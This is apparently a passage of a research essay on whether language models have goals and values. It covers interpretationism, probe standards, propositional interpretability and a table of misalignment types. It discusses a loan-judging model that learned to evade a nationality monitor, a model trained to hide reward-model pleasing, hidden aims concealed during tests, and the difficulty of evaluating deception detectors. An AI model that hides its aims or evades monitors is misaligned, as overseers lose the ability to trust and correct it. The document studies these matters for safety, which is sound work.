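According to interpretationism, a view some philosophers hold, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, a goal doesn't have to be a separate thing inside the system. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) set out interpretationism in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, and Smolin and Wilder start from that definition when testing whether models act on stable beliefs.

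Simple versions of interpretationism may imply that a thermometer has beliefs and desires. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Dennett avoids this by counting a system as having beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains its behavior better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device. The paper concludes that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires on every viable version of interpretationism.

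Fitted utilities are the kind of evidence an interpretationist would want. To meet Dennett's condition, they would have to explain a model's choices better than a shallow rule such as picking whichever option sounds like good news. Smolin and Wilder's evidence is stronger, but it concerns beliefs rather than goals.

A model that wants something should also try harder to get it, but this is hard to test. The forum post *Do LLMs have desires* describes a search for tasks on which a model would do better if it tried harder. Telling models that they were competing for a prestigious international award didn't raise their scores on GPQA, AIME 2024 or LiveCodeBench, which test science, mathematics and coding. The models were apparently already doing their best, so promising them a reward on those tests couldn't have revealed any desire for it.

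The main objection to interpretationism is that several goals can predict the same actions. In the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, "reach a door" and "reach something red" both predict everything the agent does in training. An interpretationist can answer that what the agent would do in other mazes also counts. Then the only goals that can't be told apart are those that would lead to the same actions in every possible situation. Smith and colleagues give an everyday example of similar vagueness. Someone who has left a keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, and there may be no further fact about which they believe.

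I think this answer works as an account of what a goal is, and that the remaining vagueness doesn't matter for safety, because goals that always produce the same actions do the same damage. But it doesn't help a tester predict what the agent would do in a maze that hasn't been built. For an interpretationist, the best reason to study activations would be to predict those actions.

Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also explain the same behavior. A model that writes code with a security hole may want to cause harm, or it may believe that the code is safe or that the user asked for the hole. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle in which knowing any two helps infer the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal is trying to eat, escape, fight or mate, and infer its beliefs from that, but with a language model both the beliefs and the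 desires are uncertain.

Interpretation doesn't have to rely on behavior alone. Chalmers contrasts two philosophers who tried to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behavior, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts. Lewis's version was never practical for people, but researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network and rerun it under different conditions.

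### Four standards applied to values

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote the four standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* for beliefs, not values. They recommend examining models' internal representations partly because the usual ways of measuring beliefs fail on models. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought models' behavior was too limited to reveal beliefs. That reason is weaker than it was in 2024, because many models now work as agents. The standards are still useful for values, although each needs some adjustment.

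Accuracy is the hardest criterion to carry over from beliefs to values. A belief probe should give the right answer on settled facts that the model must have learned, but there is no list of correct answers for a model's values. Researchers check value probes against the model's choices instead, so a probe that correctly read a concealed value would look inaccurate. When researchers plant an objective in a model, they know the correct answer, but planting may also make the objective unusually easy to find.

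Coherence requires, among other things, that a measurement work on combinations. If a probe can read the model's belief in two sentences, it should also work on the sentence that joins them with "and". Similarly, a measurement of values should give a gamble or a bundle a score that fits the scores of its parts. This would be a harder test than ranking options consistently, which every probe does automatically. Mazeika and colleagues ran a version of it on models' choices between gambles, but Gilg and colleagues' probe scored single tasks.

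The preference vector meets uniformity only in part, since it carries over to new topics and some personas but not to the retrained Qwen.

To count as used, a representation must affect the output in a way that fits its role. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone asks a model what to take out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, it should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper. Changing a value should instead change which outcomes the model pursues, without changing its view of the facts. By that test, the Valence-Assent Axis is a poor candidate for a value, because steering along it made models defend false claims about the alphabet. The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it may have the same problem.

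Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must stay stable over a conversation. Stability matters more for goals, since a model that dropped its objective after ten messages couldn't carry out a plan that needed a hundred. If a harmful goal underwent reversals like those Lampinen and colleagues found for truth, the model would be less able to pursue it, but monitoring the goal along a fixed direction would also be less reliable.

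### Telling a goal from other states

A direction can represent a harmful outcome without representing it as a goal. Chalmers points out that a model whose concepts for "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or a rule against it. Even a complete statement doesn't show which attitude the model has toward it, since believing that lenders often deny loans to a certain group is different from aiming to deny that group loans. He calls the study of attitudes such as beliefs and goals propositional interpretability, and proposes a "thought log" of them as a long-term target. For a chess player, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

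Current tools are far from producing such a log. Chalmers notes that a standard probe tests for statements chosen in advance, so it can't reveal a goal nobody thought to look for. He also notes that people commonly decide what an internal state represents either by the information it carries, as with probes, or by its effects, as with steering. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas, and effects often leave several interpretations open, so many theorists now combine the two. For a goal, I would give more weight to effects. A state that correlates perfectly with deception might be the model's goal of deceiving or its recognition that someone else is lying, and only its effects on the model's own actions would distinguish them.

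Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can draw such distinctions without extensive behavioral tests. They compare believing something with accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept a client's story during a trial. Both states guide what a person says, and a probe could easily fail to distinguish them. Separating them requires varying the evidence and the stakes, since belief responds to evidence while acceptance also changes with the stakes.

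Friedman and Duede see a similar problem with desire. One account they discuss lists eight signs of it, including acting to bring something about, believing that it is good, and paying attention to information about it. Researchers could look for some of these signs in activations, but Friedman and Duede suspect that observing choices across many situations will also matter, so even perfect access to a model's internals may not be enough to determine what it wants. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) also considers both internal representations and dispositions to act.

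Smith and colleagues explain why behavioral evidence is also hard to interpret. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to mislead an opponent. They discuss a model trained to judge loan applications, which was rewarded for favoring applicants of certain nationalities and penalized if a monitor caught it mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. The model may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of phrasing. Changing what the model knows about the monitor could help distinguish these possibilities, since a model that was planning would have a reason to adapt, while a habit would probably stay the same.

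Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues found that when a system prompt told Gemini it was Qwen, getting Gemini to drop that identity was very difficult. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They suggest that the first prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and it would be wrong to call it a lie, whether because a lie detector flagged it or because Gemini gives a different answer elsewhere.

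"Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs" mainly concludes that researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception, so they can't check whether a detector works, whether it uses probes or only questions the model. The paper is more hopeful about finding such examples in agents, whose actions can contradict what they say, than in models that only converse.

### Four combinations

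A model's internals and its behavior can each be coherent or incoherent, which gives four combinations. For each combination, the table lists the form a misalignment would take, the closest result so far, and the evidence most likely to reveal it.

| | Coherent behavior | Incoherent behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent internals** | One wrong aim, which the model pursues steadily or hides until it has an opportunity. Closest result: Qwen retrained as a sadist, which usually chose harmful tasks. Choices reveal an open aim. A hidden one probably takes both varied tests and interventions on activations. | Bad behavior that looks random but has one cause. Closest result: emergent misalignment, where removing one direction nearly eliminated a model's bad answers. Best caught by comparing activations before and after training, then removing what changed. |
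| **Incoherent internals** | A steady harmful pattern with no single objective behind it. Closest result: Qwen-3.5-122B, whose choices fit one scale although steering hardly moved them. Best caught by testing behavior in many situations. | Accidents and short-lived aims that differ between conversations. Closest result: Gemma after the chakras conversation, when its answers and its truth direction both reversed. Best caught by monitoring the model in use. |

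The sadist was easy to catch because it acted on its preferences. Nobody has yet shown a model that developed a coherent aim in ordinary training and hid it during tests. The model trained to please reward models and hide this is only a partial substitute, because its developers chose both the aim and the concealment.

A system can behave consistently without a matching structure inside. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Its opponent can learn to expect them, yet the program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks, because each one results from a separate search through possible moves. The example is imperfect because the program does have one overall objective, to win. A closer case would be a language model with thousands of unrelated habits that all happen to favor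 one company. Hubinger and colleagues wouldn't call that a mesa-objective, but customers would get the same biased advice as they would from a model that had one.

Confirming that a model belongs in this group is hard. The failure to steer Qwen may mean that it has no single preference, or that its preference is spread over many directions and the steering targeted only one of them. The diagnosis matters less here than for a hidden aim, because a collection of habits includes no overall plan that would lead the model to behave well during tests. Behavioral tests should therefore find the pattern if they cover enough situations. The exception is a habit triggered by signs of testing, which a model could also learn in training.

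Whether a model's behavior counts as an accident or a steady aim depends on how long the observer watches. Over many conversations, Gemma's answers about chakras were inconsistent, but within the one where it called itself a god, they were consistently wrong. If goals belong to the personas a model plays, a harmful aim could be coherent for the length of one conversation and absent from the next. Such an aim could do damage if the conversation were a long task with access to important systems, and a test in a fresh conversation would probably miss it.
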